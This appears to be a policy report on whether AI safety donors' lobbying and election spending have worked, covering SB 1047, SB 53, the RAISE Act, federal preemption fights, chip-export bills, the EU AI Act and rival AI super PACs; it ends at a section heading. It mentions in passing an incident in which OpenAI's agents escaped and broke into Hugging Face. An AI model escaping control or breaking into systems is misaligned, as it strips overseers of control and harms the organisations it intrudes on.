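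Advocates rarely win, and when they do, it is often late. In the study of 98 issues, groups were already lobbying on 62 before the study began and still were two years later. A funder that judged its grantees after two years would have stopped supporting many groups that later won. It might also have rewarded a group that happened to be working on an issue when a scandal or an election made change possible.

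Even after a win, a funder can't easily tell how much was due to each of a dozen organisations, several politicians and luck. Grantees have an incentive to claim a large share of the credit. A good lobbyist may instead let a senator take it, which helps the cause but leaves the funder with less evidence of the lobbyist's impact.

A lobbying tactic is less likely than a vaccine to keep working from one year to the next, because opponents can learn to counter it. For this reason, Teles and Schmitt doubted that funders could find a set of best practices and copy them. They saw evaluation as "a craft requiring judgment and tacit knowledge". They advised funders to judge whole organisations over many years and to spread their money across several long shots, expecting most to fail.

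This advice is hard to follow without political experience, which few AI safety grantmakers had in 2025 by Green-Lowe's count. It also gives outsiders little way to check a funder's judgement. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a more structured method, in which a funder scores each campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions. Scoring would make a funder record its reasons before it knew the result, but it couldn't measure how much difference the funder's own money made.

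Researchers can't use statistics to measure the effect of lobbying reliably when that effect is small. Suppose a grant raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 11%. To detect this reliably in an experiment, a researcher would need almost 15,000 bills with a grant and as many without one. A donor who uses an estimate of one percentage point is therefore relying on somebody's judgement.

### When is one percentage point worth $5 million?

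Suppose a donor could fund a $5 million campaign that would raise an AI law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign's expected benefit is 1% of the law's value, so the donation breaks even if the law is worth $500 million.

To estimate the law's value, she might start with an AI disaster that would kill a million people. If she values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the law would reduce the probability of this disaster by 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $1 billion, and the one-point increase would be worth $10 million, twice what she paid. But if the law would reduce the probability by only 1 in 100,000, the increase would be worth $1 million, and she would lose 80 cents of every dollar.

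No one can currently measure the difference between those two probabilities. The effect of the campaign is just as uncertain. The next table compares one percentage point with 0.05 points, Kang's estimate of what a coalition could gain by spending $3 million to support a policy.

| Value of the law | Expected benefit of 1 point | Expected benefit of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
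| $1 billion | $10 million | $500,000 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |

If a $5 million gift raises the law's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points, the law has to be worth $10 billion for the gift to break even. A donor who thinks the law might prevent human extinction could easily value it that highly. By the same test, she could justify funding almost any campaign, or almost any research project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. It would be more useful for her to compare how much a $5 million gift to each would reduce the risk.

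Breaking even may not be enough for a donor who uses ordinary values. If a research grant would produce $10 of benefit per dollar, the campaign has to match that. A campaign that raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would then need the law to be worth $5 billion, not $500 million. Taxes can raise the required value further, because a gift to a 501(c)(4) has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar as a deductible gift to charity. The required value is also higher if the law would probably pass a few years later anyway, since the campaign then gains only those years of protection. The campaign could also do harm if the law it helps pass does more harm than good.

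## What have funded campaigns on AI laws achieved?

Groups that AI safety donors support have helped pass safety laws in California and New York, and helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. They lost two big fights, over California's first safety bill in 2024 and over a federal bill on chip exports in 2025. The California and New York laws mostly make AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

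### California's SB 1047

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill. The sponsor usually proposes the idea, helps draft the bill and organises support, while a legislator takes it through the legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode), have received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic inequality.

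The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and take steps to limit the risks they found.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the AI bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI had only started lobbying California officials that year. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Google spent $10 million there in 2024 to defeat AI rules and a separate bill to fund journalism. Some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also publicly opposed the AI bill.

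Wiener and the sponsors made major concessions to get the bill passed. The August 2024 amendments removed a planned new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also removed a provision that would have let the state attorney general sue a developer for negligence before a catastrophe had happened. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, noted that several of the changes had come from Anthropic. The Assembly then passed the bill by 49 votes to 15.

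Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill used size and cost to determine which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, and that a large model would face strict rules even for routine tasks.

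Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the lobbying influenced him. The companies wanted a veto, but so did some university researchers with no obvious financial interest. Public opinion was not the obstacle, since a YouGov poll cited in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, although few of them can have known much about it.

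The campaign for SB 1047 lost, but it had some effect. In 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend better rules, which he would have had little reason to do then if the bill had never reached his desk. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

### SB 53, a year later

The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on their recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it again, this time with the Secure AI Project, a newer AI safety group. An official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways in which the bill became narrower "to address opposition concerns". The most important were probably these:

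- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The main duties now applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- Contractors, such as the outside experts who test models, lost their protection as whistleblowers.

Several trade associations wanted further changes, and two industry groups opposed the bill outright. Anthropic supported it. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

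The law requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine the company for breaking its own plan, but the law sets no standard that the plan has to meet. A company may also weaken its plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to write a plan.

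Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, so the law probably had little immediate effect on their behaviour. Anthropic argued that competition might later tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures if these stayed voluntary. On that view, the law's main benefit would be preventing such cuts.

Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the law as the end of a multi-year campaign by Wiener and the three sponsors. Official documents support much of this claim, although groups often exaggerate their influence. The documents name the sponsors and trace SB 53 to an expert report that exists because of SB 1047. The sponsors can't claim all the credit, because Newsom had asked for a similar law and the support of a leading AI company must have made it easier to sign.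 Without the campaign, another legislator might have passed something similar in 2027, in which case the campaign got California the law about two years earlier.

### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and Encode was among the groups that supported it. AI industry donors later campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. The bill went further than SB 53 in one important respect, because it would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*).

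New York's governor can bargain over a bill after it has passed by agreeing to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill with the changes she wants. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language very close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. They got her to restore some of their provisions, and she signed the bill on December 19.

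| | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | No | No | Yes | No |

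New York kept its shorter deadline and gained a new state office to receive the reports, but it lost the ban, the only provision in the table that could have kept a model off the market.

Gounardes blamed the industry for much of this. He told San Francisco Public Press that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups had worked together against the bill, and that well-funded organisations had flooded New Yorkers with online advertisements and text messages. He is hardly neutral, but the industry would have wanted this result if it could not get a veto.

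California's campaign had a mixed effect in New York. It let Hochul sign a safety law without making her state the first to have one, but it also gave her a weaker text to substitute for the New York bill's. Donors deserve less credit for the RAISE Act than for SB 53, because Bores, a former software engineer with a strong interest in AI, might well have written a bill without any outside group.

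Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law on audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California had dropped audits, so a weak law in one state does not have to set the limit for the next. It is harder to tell who brought about the Illinois law, because Illinois does not name outside sponsors on its bills as California does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but this probably did not prompt the legislature to pass the bill, because its regular session normally ends in May.

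### Stopping Congress from overriding the states

These laws would matter little if Congress could cancel them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the Republican budget bill. Budget bills have to be about money, so his version offered states $500 million for AI development through a federal broadband programme and excluded those that regulated AI heavily. Democrats believed the excluded states might also lose broadband money they had already been promised, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

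On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had campaigned against it.

The victory was harder than the margin suggests, because the outcome depended on a handful of Republican votes. A few days before the vote, Cruz had agreed a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI. She then withdrew because she decided the compromise did not protect them well enough. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, nearly every senator had reason to vote against it, and even Cruz did.

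Like the safety groups, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone. A senator was surely more likely to listen to her own governor than to a small group from Washington. The safety groups may have helped by keeping attention on the moratorium, which was one provision in an enormous budget bill, but it could easily have failed without them.

Supporters of preemption have tried several other routes since then:

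- In December 2025, Republican leaders gave up on adding it to the annual defence bill, after opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors.
- On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a national standard, and House Republicans looked for a way to attach preemption to children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.
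- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would already override some state AI laws.

None of these campaigns had produced a federal statute by early December 2026. Preemption failed twice in 2025, even though the industry was spending heavily on lobbying. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

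Colorado nevertheless backed away from the broad AI law it passed in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A group that defends state laws in Congress can therefore win every vote there and still see a state weaken its own law.

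Congress may now pass a different kind of law. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. It would make frontier developers publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, but it would also stop states from adding duties in these areas. In November Trahan announced that she was rewriting it as "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Safety groups critical of the bill had wanted this change, and ARI had run advertisements against her over the earlier draft. But Democrats had just won the House, which explains the change at least as well as pressure from these groups does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by the end of November.

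### The GAIN AI Act and chip exports

The December 2025 defence bill left out preemption, but it also left out the GAIN AI Act, which many safety groups wanted. The act would have required chipmakers to fill American orders for advanced AI chips before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Supporters hoped it would slow China's progress in AI and keep the most powerful chips where the United States could monitor them. ARI backed the act, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has made export controls one of its priorities.

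The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the act, and negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

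This was a clear defeat, even though the safety side had unusually good allies, since many members of both parties want to be tough on China. The administration's opposition probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbying budget. Across the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, a president who defended existing policy also made change much less likely.

On that one defence bill, safety groups helped to block the preemption that technology companies wanted, and the companies blocked the chip controls that safety groups wanted. Both sides succeeded only in blocking provisions. SB 1047 fits this pattern, since a single veto was enough to stop it.

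The defeat may not be permanent. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November a scandal at Nvidia involving a customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China revived congressional interest in chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating language from four chip bills for the next defence bill, and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. One of the four was the Chip Security Act, on which the Action Fund and others had worked since 2025. If it passes, these groups can fairly claim some of the credit, though the scandal will have created the opportunity.

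### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A system that sorted job applications, for example, would face strict rules. A large language model has no single use, so its developer could have escaped almost all the duties, leaving them to the smaller companies that built products on it.

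The Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels to close this gap. Large American developers resisted. OpenAI, for instance, told European officials in 2022 that its models were not in themselves high-risk. Governments holding the EU's rotating presidency first proposed to leave general-purpose systems largely out of the law, but in May 2022 the French presidency put forward rules for them. In late 2023 France changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The rules survived long negotiations that December.

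The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are stricter than anything in California or New York. Every developer of such a model has to document it. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

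The timing gives the Institute some claim to influence. France proposed its rules six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about language models and a handful of informed lobbyists could make a difference. But legislators might well have added rules anyway, because leaving such models out would have been hard to defend once ChatGPT became famous, and members of the European Parliament, academics and consumer groups also pushed for them. The Institute's best claim is therefore that it got the subject into the draft early, which is a weaker claim than the California sponsors can make.

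### What else could explain the wins?

Most Americans are wary of AI. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that in a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, only 32% were confident about AI and 17% wanted it used more. This wariness must have helped to block preemption, because senators had little to gain with voters by protecting AI companies from state laws. But public opinion alone did not produce safety laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though the public supported it. Much of the fighting was also over details on which voters have no view, such as whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days.

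Child-safety and labour groups brought members and political connections that AI safety groups lack. Trade unions supported SB 53, and more than a hundred Hollywood stars supported SB 1047. Blackburn's change of mind in 2025 had more to do with concern for children and musicians than with the risk of human extinction. In his executive order, Trump said that any federal law should leave state child-safety laws alone, which suggests that the White House saw those laws as the hardest to attack. Allies like these make it easier for a donor's campaign to win, but they may settle for a deal that protects children and drops the rules on catastrophic risk.

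The best alternative explanation for the preemption victories is that state officials were defending their own powers. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, insisted that an executive order could not stop his state from regulating AI. He and others would have fought for state powers whether or not AI safety donors existed. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, said the main argument of the moratorium's critics was simpler: "you can't preempt something with nothing", according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). Congress was offering to remove the states' rules without writing any of its own. This objection does not apply to a bill that contains rules, such as the FRONTIER Act, so donors should not expect the next fight to go like the last one.

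These factors explain the content of the state laws much less well. Governors can defend states' rights without writing an AI law, and child-safety groups had other bills to work on. The case for crediting donor-funded groups is therefore strongest in California, where they helped draft two bills and kept working after a veto.

The AI incidents of 2026 came too late to explain any of the victories of 2025, but they may explain some of what has happened since. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, and the Trump administration began to consider requiring government clearance before companies release certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The same administration had spent months attacking state rules. The FRONTIER Act appeared in the same week as the news about OpenAI's escaped agents, but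 its draft had come out seven weeks earlier, so the incident drew attention to the bill but did not create it.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that advocates should have policies ready for such a moment, including some that have no chance of passing when they are drafted. The FRONTIER Act offers some support for this. Its system of licensed outside reviewers closely resembles a model that the nonprofit Fathom (2026) says it developed and promoted nationally. The proposal was already in the bill when the public learned about the break-in. But the bill had still not reached the House floor by December, five months after one of the most alarming AI incidents so far.

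## What has election spending on AI achieved?

Since 2025 both sides of the AI debate have tried to influence elections as well as legislation. The two main networks say they spent at least $117 million between them on the 2026 midterm elections. There is little evidence that the money changed many results, and in at least one race it may have helped the other side.

### The Flynn campaign of 2022

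AI safety donors had already lost one expensive election. In May 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI governance and pandemic policy, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to support him, an unusually large sum for a first-time candidate in a House primary. Flynn came second with about 13,000 votes, or about 18% of the total, which means the super PAC spent roughly $800 for each vote he received. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%.

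The spending became an issue in the campaign. Flynn grew up in Oregon but had spent much of his career elsewhere, and many voters first heard of him through advertisements that a cryptocurrency billionaire had paid for. House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership in Congress, then spent about $1 million to support him. Flynn's rivals condemned this, and Latino Democrats who supported Salinas were angry that party money was being used against her.

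One race can't show that such spending never works. Flynn had no political record, and he might have finished much lower without the advertisements. But donors could see that a huge advantage in money had not made up for a lack of local support.

### Two networks

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake built a very large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones. Its spending could also influence politicians it had never attacked, because it might attack them next. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to HR NEWS (2026). Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it.

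| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | Stricter safeguards, with state laws left in force |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
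| Congressional candidates elected | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

A few very rich people supplied most of Leading the Future's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). The network claimed in April 2026 to have raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but part of that was only promised, including a second $25 million that Brockman later decided not to give.

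Public First has both corporate and personal money, which have different uses. Anthropic's $40 million went to the nonprofit, Public First Action, on terms that rule out election spending. If the nonprofit kept to those terms, the nearly $10 million it passed to the Democratic super PAC must have come from other donors. The network's bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million, according to Axios.

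Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Scripps News attributed half of it to Anthropic. That half seems to include both of Anthropic's gifts, although the second came in July.

### Why do the totals disagree?

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Sataua took from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That total includes smaller groups but is still much less than the $117 million that the two networks claim. The networks' totals can also cover state races, nonprofit advertising that isn't reported in election filings, gifts to other committees, and staff. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

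The gap is much wider for Public First than for Leading the Future. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That accounts for about $37 million of its $54 million. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in primaries, so Public First spent about $23 million of that. It had added only $1.1 million in general election races by late October, so about $24 million of its $63 million appears as direct spending for or against congressional candidates.

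These figures come from different counts with different closing dates, so the subtraction is rough. Still, Public First appears to be the bigger spender by the networks' own totals, but the smaller one in direct spending on congressional races.

### The New York primary

The most expensive race was in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to enter Congress. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target.

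Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores. Most reports say that Public First spent about $15 million for him, but HR NEWS gives $13.2 million, based on election filings. Other super PACs brought the total for Bores to more than $18 million, according to Encode AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that one of them, which belonged to the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, had spent nearly $2 million by the day before the vote.

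Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million to help elect him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

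Bores lost by four points. Leading the Future's advertisements may have made that difference, or they may have helped him by letting him campaign as the candidate the AI industry feared. Bores believes they drew attention to AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported the RAISE Act, pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. He took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Both men had reasons to play down the industry's power, but Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money could explain the result without Think Big.

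It is also unclear how much the race mattered for AI policy, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Bores knew far more about AI than most legislators and might have persuaded colleagues, which could have been worth a great deal. But if Lasher votes the same way on AI bills as Bores would have, a Bores win would have bought expertise and energy for Public First's $15 million, but not an extra vote.

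The race hurt Leading the Future even though the candidate it opposed lost. Brockman dropped his second gift after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that some OpenAI employees fund, launched in June.

### What happened in November?

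Public First's winners included two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. If its money decided any race, it may have been the March primary in North Carolina that Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one of the network's super PACs had spent more than $1.6 million to support her. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Her progressive challenger, Nida Allam, might also have supported strict AI rules, so again the spending could have affected policy less than it affected the result.

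Both networks mostly stayed out of close general election races. The table shows five in which they or their allies spent money.

| Candidate | Supported by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an ally | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican), Montana | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican), North Carolina | Leading the Future | Over $500,000 | Lost |
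| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (Republican), Florida | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican), Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Moskowitz and Singer ran against each other, so the race was a direct contest between the two networks. Public First spent more than three times as much as the other network, and its candidate lost.

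Guardrails Alliance did better. It spent over $1 million each against Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Gomez's defeat is the more interesting one because he is an incumbent Democrat, so voters turning against Republicans can't explain it. But one upset is too little evidence to conclude that the money caused it.

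### Why don't win rates measure effect?

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. But Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A group whose spending had no effect could still expect about 41 wins if it backed 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning.

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31% of it on competitive races. A group that tries to change results has to support candidates who might lose, so its win rate will usually be lower.

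Win rates also count every race equally, regardless of how much was spent on it. White's *Election results* examines primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs for 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their money was on the winning side. Public First spent almost a quarter of its claimed total on the Bores campaign alone.

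Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it. Comparing them with similar candidates who got no AI money would help a little, but the networks did not choose candidates at random. Kalla and Broockman's experiments give a better reason to doubt that the spending had much effect, although they tell us more about general elections than about primaries, where both networks spent most of their money.

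Election spending can also be worthwhile to a donor even if it changes no result. A safe incumbent may be grateful, or may take the donor's calls. This could matter more to Leading the Future than to Public First, because a group that wants to stop a bill needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

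But candidates don't always side with the groups that back them. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped in the race for governor of Florida, won and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### Did voters turn against AI, or against Republicans?

Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. Shortly before the election, however, HR NEWS wrote that polls did not show voters ranking AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both findings can be true, because people often agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it but don't choose it from a long list.

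Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, and much of that opposition came from concern about electricity bills. People who voted against a data centre may have no view on whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

The swing to the Democrats explains the results of most of the close races at least as well as AI does. In the table above, four of the five Republicans lost and the only Democrat won. The Republican who won, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Singer, supported by the network that wants stricter AI rules, lost to Moskowitz, supported by the network that wants lighter ones. If voters had mainly been choosing between positions on AI regulation, that race should have gone the other way.

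Graham's defeat is the best evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate. She lost by more than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". However, most of the money came in the last weeks because the seat already looked vulnerable, so the spending can't be the main cause of her weakness.

Public hostility to AI may have contributed to the Democrats' gains. If so, AI influenced the election mainly through opinions that neither network had created.

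### Does spending provoke more spending?

In the essay that criticised ARI's advertisements, Leicht also argued that the New York race shows the problem with concentrated election spending. AI safety money flows through a few well-known organisations, so opponents can easily tell which candidates it supports. Leading the Future then has reason to attack those candidates, both to keep its rivals' allies out of Congress and to deny its rivals a public victory. Public First has the same reasons to attack candidates backed by Leading the Future, so both networks end up spending in the same districts.

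Leicht thinks this spending does harm beyond the wasted money. Every race that attracts AI money becomes a race about AI, and candidates elsewhere decide the subject is too dangerous to discuss. Party leaders advise members not to take a position. Leicht also argues that an opponent can undo a campaign with a fraction of its budget. He would prefer many separate groups with different politics, which would be harder to attack as a bloc. He expects further spending to add little once a group has enough money to win and keep a politician's interest.

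Leicht reports a counterargument from political operatives that defending Bores could be worthwhile even though he lost. If nobody had defended him, Leading the Future would have gained Fairshake's reputation for ending the careers of politicians who cross its donors. It could then have influenced hundreds of legislators without spending anything on them. Instead, the operatives argue, other legislators saw that an attack brings a large response.

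Some evidence supports this reply. Leading the Future spent cautiously after June, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won in June. But Public First also withdrew from most general election races, and the public's growing dislike of AI gave both networks reason to be careful and would have reassured legislators even without Public First.

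Leicht's claim that candidates avoid AI has weakened since he made it in the summer. By November, dozens of Democrats had won on platforms hostile to the technology industry. But most talked about data centres and jobs, so politicians may still be reluctant to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. The New York race is poor evidence that a small budget can defeat a large one, because Bores might have lost without Think Big's advertisements.

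The reply justifies answering an attack, but it is a weaker justification for spending almost twice as much as the attacker, since a smaller campaign could also have shown other legislators that Bores had defenders. Even Fairshake's reputation may not last. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, in 2024, and he won a Senate seat again in 2026.

### Gifts to candidates

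AI safety donors also give hard money directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave more than $12,500 on average, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500, and three donors together gave about $285,000. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000.

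Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, and Wiener received more than $110,000. Mission Local later reported that Wiener had received $200,000 from 34 Anthropic employees and $93,000 from 17 people who apparently work at OpenAI. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours have also given to one or both candidates. These are personal gifts, separate from their employers' grants. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

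A dollar of hard money is usually worth more to a campaign than a dollar that a super PAC spends. The candidate controls the message and can use the money to hire staff or organise events. An outside group can embarrass the candidate it supports, and the candidate can't stop it. Broadcasters also have to offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election, while super PACs pay market prices. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for SecureAI, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and see help from super PACs as an extra.

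The contribution limits keep these gifts small. Raising $1 million for Bores's primary campaign would have required 286 people to give the $3,500 maximum. Anthropic employees' gifts to him by March came to just over 1% of what Public First spent on him. Hard money could matter more in a cheap race, or early in a campaign, when a candidate needs to hire staff and show an ability to raise money.

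## Can advocacy damage the cause or those who fund it?

Two kinds of harm have already happened. OpenAI made legal demands on small nonprofits that had criticised it, and politicians and journalists have treated some research institutes with suspicion because of their foreign ties or their funders. AI policy has also become more partisan, though donor-funded campaigns probably explain only a small part of the change. There is much less evidence that clumsy groups use up officials' patience or that exaggerated warnings make officials ignore later ones, though both are common fears.

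### How does an issue become partisan?

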